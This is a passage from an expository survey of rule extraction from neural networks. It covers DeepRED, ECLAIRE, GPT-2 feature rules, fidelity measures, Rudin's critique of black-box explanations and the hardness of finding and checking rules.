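Neither the M-of-N method nor TREPAN guarantees that its rules are true of the network. Suppose the invented neuron's threshold were 5.95 instead of 5. An application with a past bankruptcy and a missed payment, but none of the other conditions, would score 5.9, and the neuron would not mark it as risky. After averaging, any two strong inputs score 6.0, so the extracted rule would wrongly mark the application as risky. Retraining the threshold could not fix this, because the averaged weights no longer distinguish between pairs of strong inputs.

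In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) proved that their extraction method is sound, so its rules cannot misdescribe the network in this way. The method can extract nonmonotonic rules, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, for example: "Lend to applicants with a steady job, unless they have both high debt and a missed payment." Garcez and colleagues also reported very high fidelity in tests on standard examples and real-world problems.

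Soundness can make the rules longer. An exact description of the neuron with the threshold of 5.95 needs three rules:

- High debt and a past bankruptcy make the application risky.
- High debt and a missed payment make it risky.
- A past bankruptcy and a missed payment make it risky if at least one of the three weak conditions is also true.

The third rule restores the weak inputs that the M-of-N method had dropped. Without it, the description would still be sound, because the other two rules would remain true, but it would be incomplete and fail to explain some risky applications. Someone who wants short rules with a guarantee may have to accept such gaps.

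Proving that a rule is true can also take a lot of computation, though it is easy for the loan network. To check that high debt and a missed payment always lead to refusal, we only need to consider the most favourable remaining case, an applicant with a steady job. That applicant scores 0.4, so the rule holds for everyone. This works because a steady job raises both A and B. If an input raised one neuron and lowered another, its most favourable value could depend on the other inputs, and a simple check would have to go through the combinations.

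Thrun developed validity interval analysis, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of checking cases one by one. If an applicant has high debt and a missed payment, and the job input can be anything from 0 to 1, then A must lie between 0 and 0.4 and B must be 0. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.4, which proves the refusal rule in one pass. However, the analysis may fail to prove a true rule, because two neurons may each reach a high value but never for the same input. Adding their maximums then gives a score that the network never produces.

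### What depth changes

To produce rules a reader can understand, a decompositional method has to trace a deep network's last hidden layer back through all the earlier ones to the inputs. Zilke and colleagues developed DeepRED to do this, extending an older method that could handle only one hidden layer.

DeepRED first runs the training examples through the network and records the output of every neuron. It then grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. A resulting rule might be "if neuron 2 is above 0.5 and neuron 1 is at most 0.6, the answer is class 1". For each condition, such as neuron 2 being above 0.5, DeepRED grows another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another until they contain only conditions on the inputs, and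 deletes contradictory and redundant conditions along the way.

Substitution can greatly increase the number of rules. If a rule has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and the previous layer can satisfy each of them in four ways, substitution produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. If each of these has six conditions, again with four ways to satisfy each, going back one more layer produces 64 × 4⁶ = 262,144 rules. Deleting contradictions reduces the number, but DeepRED has to generate the combinations first.

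Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks, with various settings and a limit of 24 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory per run.

| Task | Neurons per layer, from input to output | Training examples | Network accuracy | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, "1" or not | 784, 10, 5, 2 | 12,056 | 98.8% | 4 of 21 |
| Letter recognition | 16, 40, 30, 26 | 1,239 | 97.3% | 26 of 36 |
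| Artificial task I | 5, 10, 5, 2 | 20,000 | 99.4% | 11 of 36 |
| Artificial task II | 5, 10, 5, 2 | 3,348 | 99.0% | 23 of 36 |
| XOR with eight inputs | 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 150 | 100% | 12 of 12 |

About 46 percent of the runs failed, mostly because they ran out of memory. DeepRED could process the digit network only after a separate program had removed unimportant inputs.

To test whether looking inside the network helped, Zilke and colleagues compared DeepRED with ordinary decision trees trained on the network's outputs. They compared the methods on fidelity to the network and number of conditions, not on accuracy against the true labels. DeepRED's best result was better on artificial task I, which involves comparisons between inputs that are hard to express in a tree, but the ordinary tree was better on artificial task II, which suits trees well.

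DeepRED's clearest success was on XOR with eight inputs, where the output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Every input always matters, so decision trees grown from the network's answers did no better than chance on new cases. DeepRED reproduced the network perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible input combinations. Zilke and colleagues had built this network by hand to combine the inputs in stages. DeepRED had to learn only a small step at each stage, which required far fewer examples.

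The final description was 128 rules with eight conditions each, one rule for every combination of inputs whose answer is 1. This is perfectly faithful, but it is effectively a lookup table. Fourteen short rules would be enough if they could refer to intermediate results, because computing XOR for eight inputs takes seven steps, each combining two values, and two rules define each step. DeepRED uses the hidden layers to find the rules but then removes all mention of those layers, which discards most of the structure that made the problem easy.

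### Avoiding the worst growth

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this multiplication of rules. Like DeepRED, ECLAIRE finds rules that predict the network's answer from a hidden layer. But when a rule has three conditions, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict from the inputs when all three are true together, instead of replacing the conditions one at a time. If that takes ten rules, and the next hidden-layer rule takes eight, the total is eighteen. ECLAIRE does this separately for every hidden layer, pools the resulting rules and classifies each case by majority vote.

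Its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers, whereas DeepRED's can grow exponentially. With the tree-growing program that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used, their upper bound on running time also grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so the method can still be slow on large datasets.

The ECLAIRE paper compared its method with an improved version of DeepRED on six tasks. One was an XOR task, which was easier than the one used to test DeepRED because only two of its ten inputs mattered, but harder because the extraction methods had to discover which two. Two tasks involved classifying breast cancers from gene activity, two came from particle physics, and the last was recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet.

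| Task | Examples | Neurons per hidden layer | Network accuracy | DeepRED: rules | DeepRED: accuracy | ECLAIRE: rules | ECLAIRE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 64, 32, 16 | 96.6% | 9,150 | 87.3% | 87 | 91.8% |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 1,980 | 128, 16 | 97.9% | 4,141 | 92.0% | 48 | 94.1% |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 1,695 | 128, 16 | 91.2% | 599 | 88.9% | 30 | 88.9% |
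| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 19,020 | 64, 32, 16 | 86.3% | 5,143 | 78.7% | 396 | 84.6% |
| Neutrinos (MiniBooNE) | 130,065 | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | unclear | 263 | 84.2% | 1,485 | 91.4% |
| Letters | 20,000 | 128, 64 | 95.0% | 16,203 | 4.1% | 1,219 | 55.7% |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the neutrino network's accuracy as 97.9 percent, which is probably a misprint, since they give the same figure for the first cancer task. ECLAIRE's rules matched the neutrino network on 94.6 percent of cases, so if the network's figure were correct, the rules would have been right at least 92.5 percent of the time, but their reported accuracy is lower. All the rule sets may look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its results on the test data.

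ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED. DeepRED had fewer rules only on the neutrino task, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to prune it heavily to make it finish within six hours. DeepRED's rule counts also varied so much that, for XOR, the standard deviation was about 16,000 rules, larger than the average.

ECLAIRE's advantage over a pedagogical method is much less clear. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also grew trees directly from the networks' outputs, without the extra inputs that TREPAN generates. On the cancer and physics tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most two percentage points higher, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On the letters task, the pedagogical rules were more accurate, at 60.8 percent. With a different tree-growing program, both methods reached about 86 percent, but ECLAIRE needed 3,706 rules and the pedagogical method 1,094.

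XOR was again the exception, since the pedagogical method found no useful rules. Looking inside a network seems to help most when the answer depends on a combination of inputs that are individually uninformative. On the other tasks, looking inside added little fidelity, and the rules were harder to read.

### Rules from transformers

Even the neutrino network had only 248 hidden neurons. Today's language models are much larger and use a different design, the transformer. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its feed-forward layers then process each token separately.

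In very small transformers, researchers can sometimes recover a rule exactly. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at each step according to a fixed rule. The rule was XOR, and Gray never trained the transformer directly on the answer for one combination of inputs. The transformer still learned that answer, helped by training signals from predictions several steps ahead. Gray then isolated the part of the network responsible and confirmed that it computes XOR exactly.

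In the earlier example of a network that copies numbers correctly only within its training range, the formula held beyond that range, but the network did not follow it there. In Gray's transformer, however, the rule and the network agree even on the case missing from training, so the rule describes the network correctly as well as being a useful generalisation. Gray leaves open when this happens in large-scale language training.

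In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity down into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They then used GPT-2's weights to work out which pairs of tokens switch each feature on or off.

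Researchers have looked for three kinds of rule that describe when a feature becomes active. In a skip-gram rule, a feature becomes active when one token follows another, possibly with other words in between. For example, one feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. In an absence rule, the presence of a token keeps a feature from becoming active. One feature usually responds to the end of a web address, but much less if "twitter" appears in the text. In a counting rule, a feature's activity depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to become more active when "games" appears several times.

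About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although the descriptions were worse in later layers. Absence rules were common too, but their exact share is unclear because the paper variously gives it as over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding the distracting word to the start of a text, which made the feature less active. People who look only at the texts that activate a feature most would easily miss such a rule, since those texts rarely contain the distracting word.

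The test of the skip-gram rules was fairly easy. For each feature, the rules had to distinguish the 100 texts that activated it most from 100 that did not activate it at all, so the test provides little evidence about texts with activations in between. The number of rules is also a problem. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. At 100 rules per feature, this sample alone would need 1.44 million rules.

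Those rules would still not describe GPT-2 small as a whole, because they cover the attention heads one at a time and leave out the feed-forward layers. They also specify when a feature becomes active, but not what it means. Friedman and colleagues have no formal description of that meaning, so a person has to work it out by reading examples.

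## Whether extracted rules describe the network faithfully

Extracted rules explain a network only if the network behaves as they state. The usual test is fidelity. Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, g(x) for the rules' output, and y for the right answer. On a test set of N inputs:

fidelity = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / N

accuracy of the rules = (number of inputs where g(x) = y) / N

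Rules that copy the network's mistakes gain fidelity and lose accuracy. If rules match the network on 95 percent of inputs, the two can differ in accuracy by at most five percentage points. But rules can be about as accurate as the network and still disagree with it on many inputs, as TREPAN's promoter tree showed.

For numerical outputs, researchers often measure fidelity as the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the simpler model reproduces. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula scored 0.92 for fidelity, so it described the network fairly well. Measured against the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the formula only 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the data predicted costs better than the one fitted to the network, scoring 0.78.

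### Rare cases and easy scores

Fidelity is an average, so common cases dominate it. Suppose a bank's network assesses 10,000 applicants and follows a sensible lending policy, except that it rejects 100 otherwise acceptable people because of their postcode. Rules that describe the policy but leave out the postcode match the network on 9,900 applicants. Their fidelity is 99 percent, yet they are wrong about every case that an auditor looking for discrimination needs to find. Another set of rules might include the postcode but differ from the network on 200 applicants with borderline incomes. Its fidelity would be 98 percent, but it would be more useful to the auditor.

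A small test set makes this worse. If the auditor checks the first set of rules on 200 random applicants, there is a 13 percent chance that the sample will include none of the 100, in which case measured fidelity would be perfect.

A score can also be high because the task is easy. If a network refuses 95 percent of applicants, the single rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 95 percent. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes comparing an explanation with a simple reference of this kind:

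skill = 1 − (explanation's disagreement with the network / reference's disagreement with the network)

Burger measures disagreement by squared differences between probabilities, but the formula also works for yes-or-no outputs. Rules with 97 percent fidelity disagree with this network on 3 percent of applicants, while "refuse everyone" disagrees on 5 percent, so the rules' skill is only 0.4.

A local explanation can fit the network well on average but poorly near the case being explained. Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then picked 50 locations where the network's output barely favoured one group over the other. Around each location, Burger fitted a simple model to the network's outputs. Over the whole neighbourhood, the average squared error was 0.054 and skill was 0.74. Close to the chosen location, the error was 0.109 and skill was 0.26.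 Only about 4 percent of the test points were that close, so they barely affected the average. Burger picked hard locations, but borderline cases are also the ones people are likely to dispute.

### Matching outputs for a different reason

Even perfect fidelity on a test set does not show that the rules use the same information as the network. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, illustrate this with two inputs that always vary together. In loan terms, suppose everyone in the data with high debt has missed a payment, and nobody else has. A network that uses only missed payments and a rule that uses only debt will agree on every applicant in the data. The rule still gives the wrong reason for the decision, and it would mislead someone who paid off the debt in the hope of getting a loan.

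The most important feature can also differ between equally faithful explanations of a prediction. Burger explained predictions of people's incomes by fitting weighted sums to a model's outputs for similar people. Shuffling feature values among those people hardly changed the explanations' average error, but it changed the most important feature in 16 to 20 percent of cases. Drawing a fresh sample without shuffling changed it in 8 percent.

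Researchers can detect a wrong feature by testing inputs that distinguish it from the right one, such as an applicant with high debt and no missed payments. But comparing outputs cannot show whether the rules and the network calculate the same way, as DeepRED's lookup table for XOR illustrates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a 2026 paper on finding the parts of a language model responsible for a task, notes that the closest available test for a shared algorithm is computationally intractable, so researchers are left comparing outputs.

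Even when researchers have full access to a network's weights, it may be unclear what it means for rules to match "the" internal computation. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 identifies who receives something in a sentence that mentions two people. They searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then for a second set that overlapped with the first as little as possible. Both sets solved the task perfectly, each with about 4 percent of the model's connections. They had 96 connections in common out of 2,351, which is close to what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues conclude that each set is a real mechanism but neither is the only one.

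Using one model to explain another raises the same problem. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (*Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026) tested whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's confidence changed. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for their answers but 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Part of this gap arises because models agree on which answer is right. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the effects could even correlate more strongly than the answers.

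*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of AI safety research, applies the concern to simplified models that researchers build to study a network's inner workings. A simplified model may add mechanisms that the original network lacks or omit some that it has. Finding no mechanism for deception in the simplified model therefore does not show that the original has none.

### Fidelity on a new population

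Explanations often have to cover people unlike those in the original data. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well they do so, using a five-layer network and records of bail decisions, school students and patients. They built each explanation using one population, such as defendants in one state, and measured its fidelity on another.

| Explanation method | Bail: original / new state | Students: original / new district | Patients: original / new county |
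|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| ROPE | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

MUSE produces rules for a model's overall behaviour. LIME and SHAP explain single cases, so Lakkaraju and colleagues combined several explanations from each to cover the whole population, which neither method was mainly designed for. Fidelity fell by 12 to 23 percent for these three methods. ROPE, the researchers' own method, looks for rules that still match the network under the worst of a range of small changes to the data. The version in the table uses a separate set of rules for each of several subgroups, and its fidelity fell by at most about 7 percent. But even ROPE's rules disagreed with the network on more than a fifth of cases in every new population.

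### How faithful is LIME?

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb direct their complaint about dropped fidelity mainly at LIME, and argue that the local explanation tools in many AI toolboxes have very low fidelity. Their evidence comes from White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, which introduces a rival method called CLEAR.

White and d'Avila Garcez test whether an explanation can predict what would change the outcome. In one of their examples, a network gives a patient a 69 percent probability of having diabetes. Their method, CLEAR, lowers the patient's glucose value in small steps and reruns the network each time. The probability reaches 50 percent, where the diagnosis changes, after a drop of 0.557 on a rescaled measure of glucose. CLEAR's explanation is an equation that approximates the network near this patient's values, and solving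 it for glucose gives a drop of 0.512, an error of 0.045. An estimate passes if its error is below 0.25, and a method's fidelity is the percentage of estimates that pass.

| Data | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, fitted with the boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

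The middle column is the fairer comparison with LIME, because CLEAR fitted its equations partly to the same boundary points it had to find in the last column's test.

This test is much stricter than checking whether outputs match. On the credit data, LIME's equations classified over 94 percent of cases correctly, with probabilities off by 8 percentage points on average, but they passed the test only 12 percent of the time. In one experiment, CLEAR's equations classified 98 percent of cases correctly but located the boundary accurately enough to pass only 59 percent of the time.

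LIME's designers did not build it for this purpose. It gives most weight to inputs very close to the case, while the boundary may be some distance away. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge the objection, but reply that a satisfactory explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. That requirement is fair for someone like Dana, who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help, but it matters less to an engineer looking for suspicious words in a text classifier.

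Burger's results on income data are milder. On average, LIME's estimate for the person being explained differed from the model's probability by 9 percentage points. When Burger replaced LIME's artificial examples with records of similar real people, the error fell to 4 points. So LIME was less faithful than it could have been, but by this measure its estimates were usually roughly right.

LIME's original paper proposed estimating faithfulness and showing it to users, so the charge of abandoning fidelity is also too strong for the paper. The charge is fairer against the software. White and d'Avila Garcez found that LIME displayed its weights but not the prediction they added up to, so users could not see when LIME's model disagreed with the model it was explaining. In an online tutorial by one of LIME's creators, the two models' predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.4 in about a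 fifth of cases. Stan and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026, found that practice still varied widely, and recommended that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a model people still need must be wrong somewhere, so better measurement will not solve the problem. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it and discard the model. When an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, users who can't tell which 10 percent is wrong cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the model either. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

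An even more important problem, according to Rudin, is that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different features from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the approximation could have used race even if COMPAS did not. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions", not explanations.

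For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to build readable models from the start. One program, CORELS, searches for the list of rules with the best balance of accuracy and brevity. On data from Broward County, Florida, it found that three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
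- anyone with more than three previous offences

Many researchers assume that readable models are less accurate. Ciatto and colleagues, for example, write that experts have observed this trade-off, and they present rule extraction as a way to avoid it. Rudin says it is a myth that the trade-off is necessary, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

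Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. When data are limited, many different models are often almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. Searching for one is therefore worthwhile, though the search may fail.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists. This would come close to a ban, since failing to find a readable model does not prove that there isn't one. Rudin's weaker alternative would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which seems much more practical.

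### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's argument applies most strongly to explanations meant to cover everything a model does. A partial explanation can be simpler than the model without being wrong. For example, the rule that the loan network refuses every applicant with both high debt and a missed payment is correct, even though it doesn't cover the network's other refusals. Sound extraction methods are designed to produce rules of this kind.

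Agreement of 90 percent also doesn't justify having no trust at all. Anyone who can run both the network and the rules can compare their outputs for each new case and send disagreements to a person. This comparison would show when the rules had failed to predict the network's output, but not whether they had predicted it for the wrong reason, so the COMPAS problem would remain.

Another reply is to accept Rudin's conclusion and deploy the extracted rules in place of the network. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, a 2021 paper, raises this possibility for a simple model with 50,000 parameters that imitates a network with 6 million. Once the simple model makes the decisions, it is automatically a faithful account of them, so it still has to be accurate but no longer has to match the network.

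Whether the network was worth training then depends on the task. The trees TREPAN extracted were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, but Eshbaugh's formula for insurance costs was less accurate than an equivalent formula fitted directly. Developers would have to try both extraction and direct fitting to see which works better for their task.

The hardest cases for Rudin are tasks such as image recognition, where individual inputs mean little. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or feathers of a particular bird, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was adapted from. Its explanations are part of its actual computation, but they don't cover how a deep network within it determines what counts as similar.

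The COMPAS comparison is also limited, because it does not show that a short list of rules can compete with a deep network. It shows only that three rules can compete with a complicated secret formula that experts designed by hand. Rudin notes that the formula might well be readable if its owner published it.

### When a better rule is a worse description

The network copied numbers correctly only up to 100, so the rule f(x) = x, which is right for every number, misdescribed it. Advocates of symbolic knowledge want extracted rules both to describe the network and to extend beyond its training data, but in this case the two aims conflict.

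Suppose that this network's outputs rise more slowly above 100, reaching 870 for an input of 1,000. A faithful description would then need two parts:

- up to 100, the output is x
- above 100, the output is about 100 + 0.856 × (x − 100)

The second part is useless as mathematics, but an engineer would need it before giving the network larger numbers. The neat rule omits the failure. A sound extraction method would have to limit the rule to the range where it holds.

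Real networks show the same conflict. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the part that locates the matching bracket. One simplified version could attend only to the single most relevant earlier bracket. It closely matched the original on most tests. But on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated the original's accuracy on these brackets.

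A simplified version of a network can generalise worse than the original. Friedman and colleagues compressed the information that a transformer uses to find the matching bracket into four numbers per token. The compressed version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but it often went wrong on new ones, where the original remained almost perfect.

Eshbaugh trained a network and a linear imitation of it to predict house prices, using districts in the middle 80 percent of incomes. The imitation's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth of districts. However, the imitation was clearly less accurate than the network in the middle range and more accurate in the richest districts, a reversal that the fidelity score did not reflect.

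The conflict disappears where the network itself has learned the general rule, as Gray's transformer did with XOR. Elsewhere, researchers have to choose whether the rules should describe the network or replace it. Rules that describe it need a stated range, outside which they should reproduce the network's failures, while rules that replace it should avoid those failures. The neurosymbolic cycle needs a description first, because people can only correct a fault they can see. If extraction turns a flawed network into a tidy general rule, people can't tell from the rule that the network still has the fault.

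## Why faithful rule sets grow too large

Rules that reproduce a network's failures need conditions for those failures, and there can be many of them. Critics who raise this objection can accept that an exact symbolic description exists. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, proved that propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", can describe any feed-forward network (one without loops) as precisely as anyone likes. But the description may be too long to read. Odense accepts this, and argues that complexity is the main difference between neural networks and logical systems. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, similarly concede that naively extracted rules are typically as hard to understand as the network.

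### How the conditions multiply

An M-of-N rule is compact because it counts. Without counting, "at least 3 of these 4 conditions are true" takes a separate if-then rule for each of the four possible sets of three, or 12 conditions in all. In general, the number of conditions is

M × (N choose M)

where "N choose M" is the number of ways to pick M things from N. No shorter list of plain if-then rules is equivalent.

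| Rule | Separate if-then rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5-of-13 | 1,287 | 6,435 |
| 64-of-128 | about 2.4 × 10³⁷ | about 1.5 × 10³⁹ |

A computer printing a billion conditions a second would need about 5 × 10²² years to print the last rule, and a layer of 128 neurons is small by modern standards.

These numbers depend heavily on the notation. "At least 64 of these 128" takes only one line plus a list of the items. XOR also needs only a few short rules if they can refer to intermediate results. The growth is therefore a strong argument against plain if-then lists, but a weaker one against symbolic descriptions in general. Even in richer notation, the intermediate results need names that mean something to the reader, and a 128-item checklist is hard to reason about, though it is easy to state.

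The objection that rule sets grow too large applies mainly to rules meant to describe the network, since rules meant to replace it can leave out its quirks. Zhou (2004) argues in *Rule Extraction* that researchers had confused these two goals.

### Finding and checking short rules

Even if a short description exists, finding it may take too long. According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and running times can grow exponentially. Golea's result also covers learning rules directly from data, so it is not a reason to prefer direct learning to extraction.

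The difficulty remains even when the network's output for every possible input has been tabulated. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a simplified proof that deciding whether a given number of if-then rules, say twenty, could reproduce such a table is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard, even though a proposed answer is quick to check. The table itself doubles in size with every extra yes-or-no input.

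Checking rules is also hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a rule holds for a network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample quickly refutes a rule, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exist. The result applies to M-of-N rules and to rules such as "more debt never improves an applicant's score".

Wurm's proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle lists requirements, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to choose values for the variables that satisfy them all. The network has one input per variable and one neuron per requirement, and its output reaches 1 only if every requirement is satisfied. The rule "the output is always below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly check any rule could also quickly tell whether any such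 puzzle has a solution, which nobody has found a way to do. Wurm also shows that it is at least as hard to check whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or whether it determines the output for every input.

All these results concern the worst case. Wurm designed the puzzle networks to be difficult, and a network that learned to recognise handwriting may be much easier. The results rule out a method that is fast for every network (unless many other problems thought to be hard are easy too), but the length of the rules for a particular trained network still has to be found by experiment.

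### A layer-by-layer test

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested the critics' claim that networks spread concepts over too many neurons for rules about individual neurons to work. D'Avila Garcez is a leading advocate of extraction and supervised Odense's doctorate, so neither researcher was hostile to the approach.

Their method describes one neuron at a time, using the neurons that feed into it:

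1. Turn each neuron into a yes-or-no condition by choosing a threshold for its output. The threshold for the neuron under study is the one that reveals most about the network's final answer. The thresholds for its inputs are those that reveal most about the neuron's own condition.
2. Rank the inputs by the size of their weights. If a weight is negative, use the opposite condition.
3. For every possible N, take the N inputs with the largest weights and try every possible M.
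4. Keep the rule with the lowest loss, a score that combines error and complexity.

For a neuron with 128 inputs, this means testing 8,256 rules, plus "always true" and "always false", instead of searching through all 2¹²⁸ sets of inputs. Odense proved that the ranking leads to the best M-of-N rule if the inputs vary independently over the same range. Inputs from real images don't meet this condition, so the search can miss better rules.

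The error of a rule R is one minus its fidelity to the neuron:

E(R) = (1/|I|) × Σ |R(x) − N(x)|

Here I is the set of test inputs, and R(x) and N(x) are each 1 or 0, depending on whether the neuron's condition is true according to the rule and in the network. Complexity is

C(R) = log(M × (N choose M)) / log(K)

where K is the number of conditions in the longest M-of-N rule that the neuron's inputs allow. A single condition scores 0, and a 64-of-128 rule for a neuron with 128 inputs scores 1. Because of the logarithms, small differences in the score can be large differences in length. For that neuron, an increase of 0.1 multiplies the number of conditions by about 8,000. The loss is

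L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

and the researchers set β higher when they want shorter rules.

One example is a neuron in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothes. Its 25 inputs are a five-by-five patch of pixels. The search found three different rules for this neuron as the penalty increased. The complexity scores and losses below follow from the formulas.

| Rule | Conditions written out | Error | Complexity | Loss, β = 0 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 1 |
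|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.181 |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

With no penalty, the longest rule scores best. With a mild penalty, the 3-of-4 rule does, and with a heavy one, a single-pixel rule does. (The paper prints a percent sign after these errors, probably by mistake, since the thesis gives similar errors as fractions.) The compromise is attractive here because cutting the conditions from 6,435 to 12 lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points.

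If the method found no good rule for a neuron, the cause might be its restriction to M-of-N rules. To test this, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared the method with CORELS, which is guaranteed to find the best rules for its settings. CORELS is also the program that found Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests. On small networks for rating cars and locating proteins, it was at most about three percentage points more accurate than the method at similar complexity. It ran out of memory on a DNA promoter network with only 25 hidden neurons, so they could not use it to check larger networks.

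The main test used three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, whose neurons respond to small patches of the image, then a layer of 128 neurons and a softmax layer, which gives each of the ten digits a probability. One network used ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Another used tanh, which levels off for large inputs, in its first two layers. The third was an autoencoder, whose first three layers learned to compress and reconstruct images before the final layer learned the digits. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the rules on 5,000 images. They gave each rule the network's real values from the previous layer, so errors couldn't build up across layers.

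In the ReLU and tanh networks, only the softmax layer had rules that were both accurate and simple enough. The layer of 128 neurons was the worst. The researchers think many of its inputs matter little individually but a lot together. In the earlier example of risky loan applications, the M-of-N method could drop three weak inputs because together they added at most 0.9. A hundred such inputs could add 30, six times the threshold, so no short rule could safely ignore them.

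Rules for the inner layers also kept some error however long they became. For hidden neurons in the tanh network, shortening the rules from a complexity of 0.18 to 0.048 raised the error only from 6.6 to 8.4 percent. Given Odense's proof, more accurate descriptions must exist, but they would need a different form, such as several thresholds for each neuron. Odense expects this to improve accuracy but increase complexity.

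The final layer was much more encouraging. The table includes three small networks from Odense's thesis, and accuracy here means agreement with the network.

| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Complexity, no penalty | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Olivetti) | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
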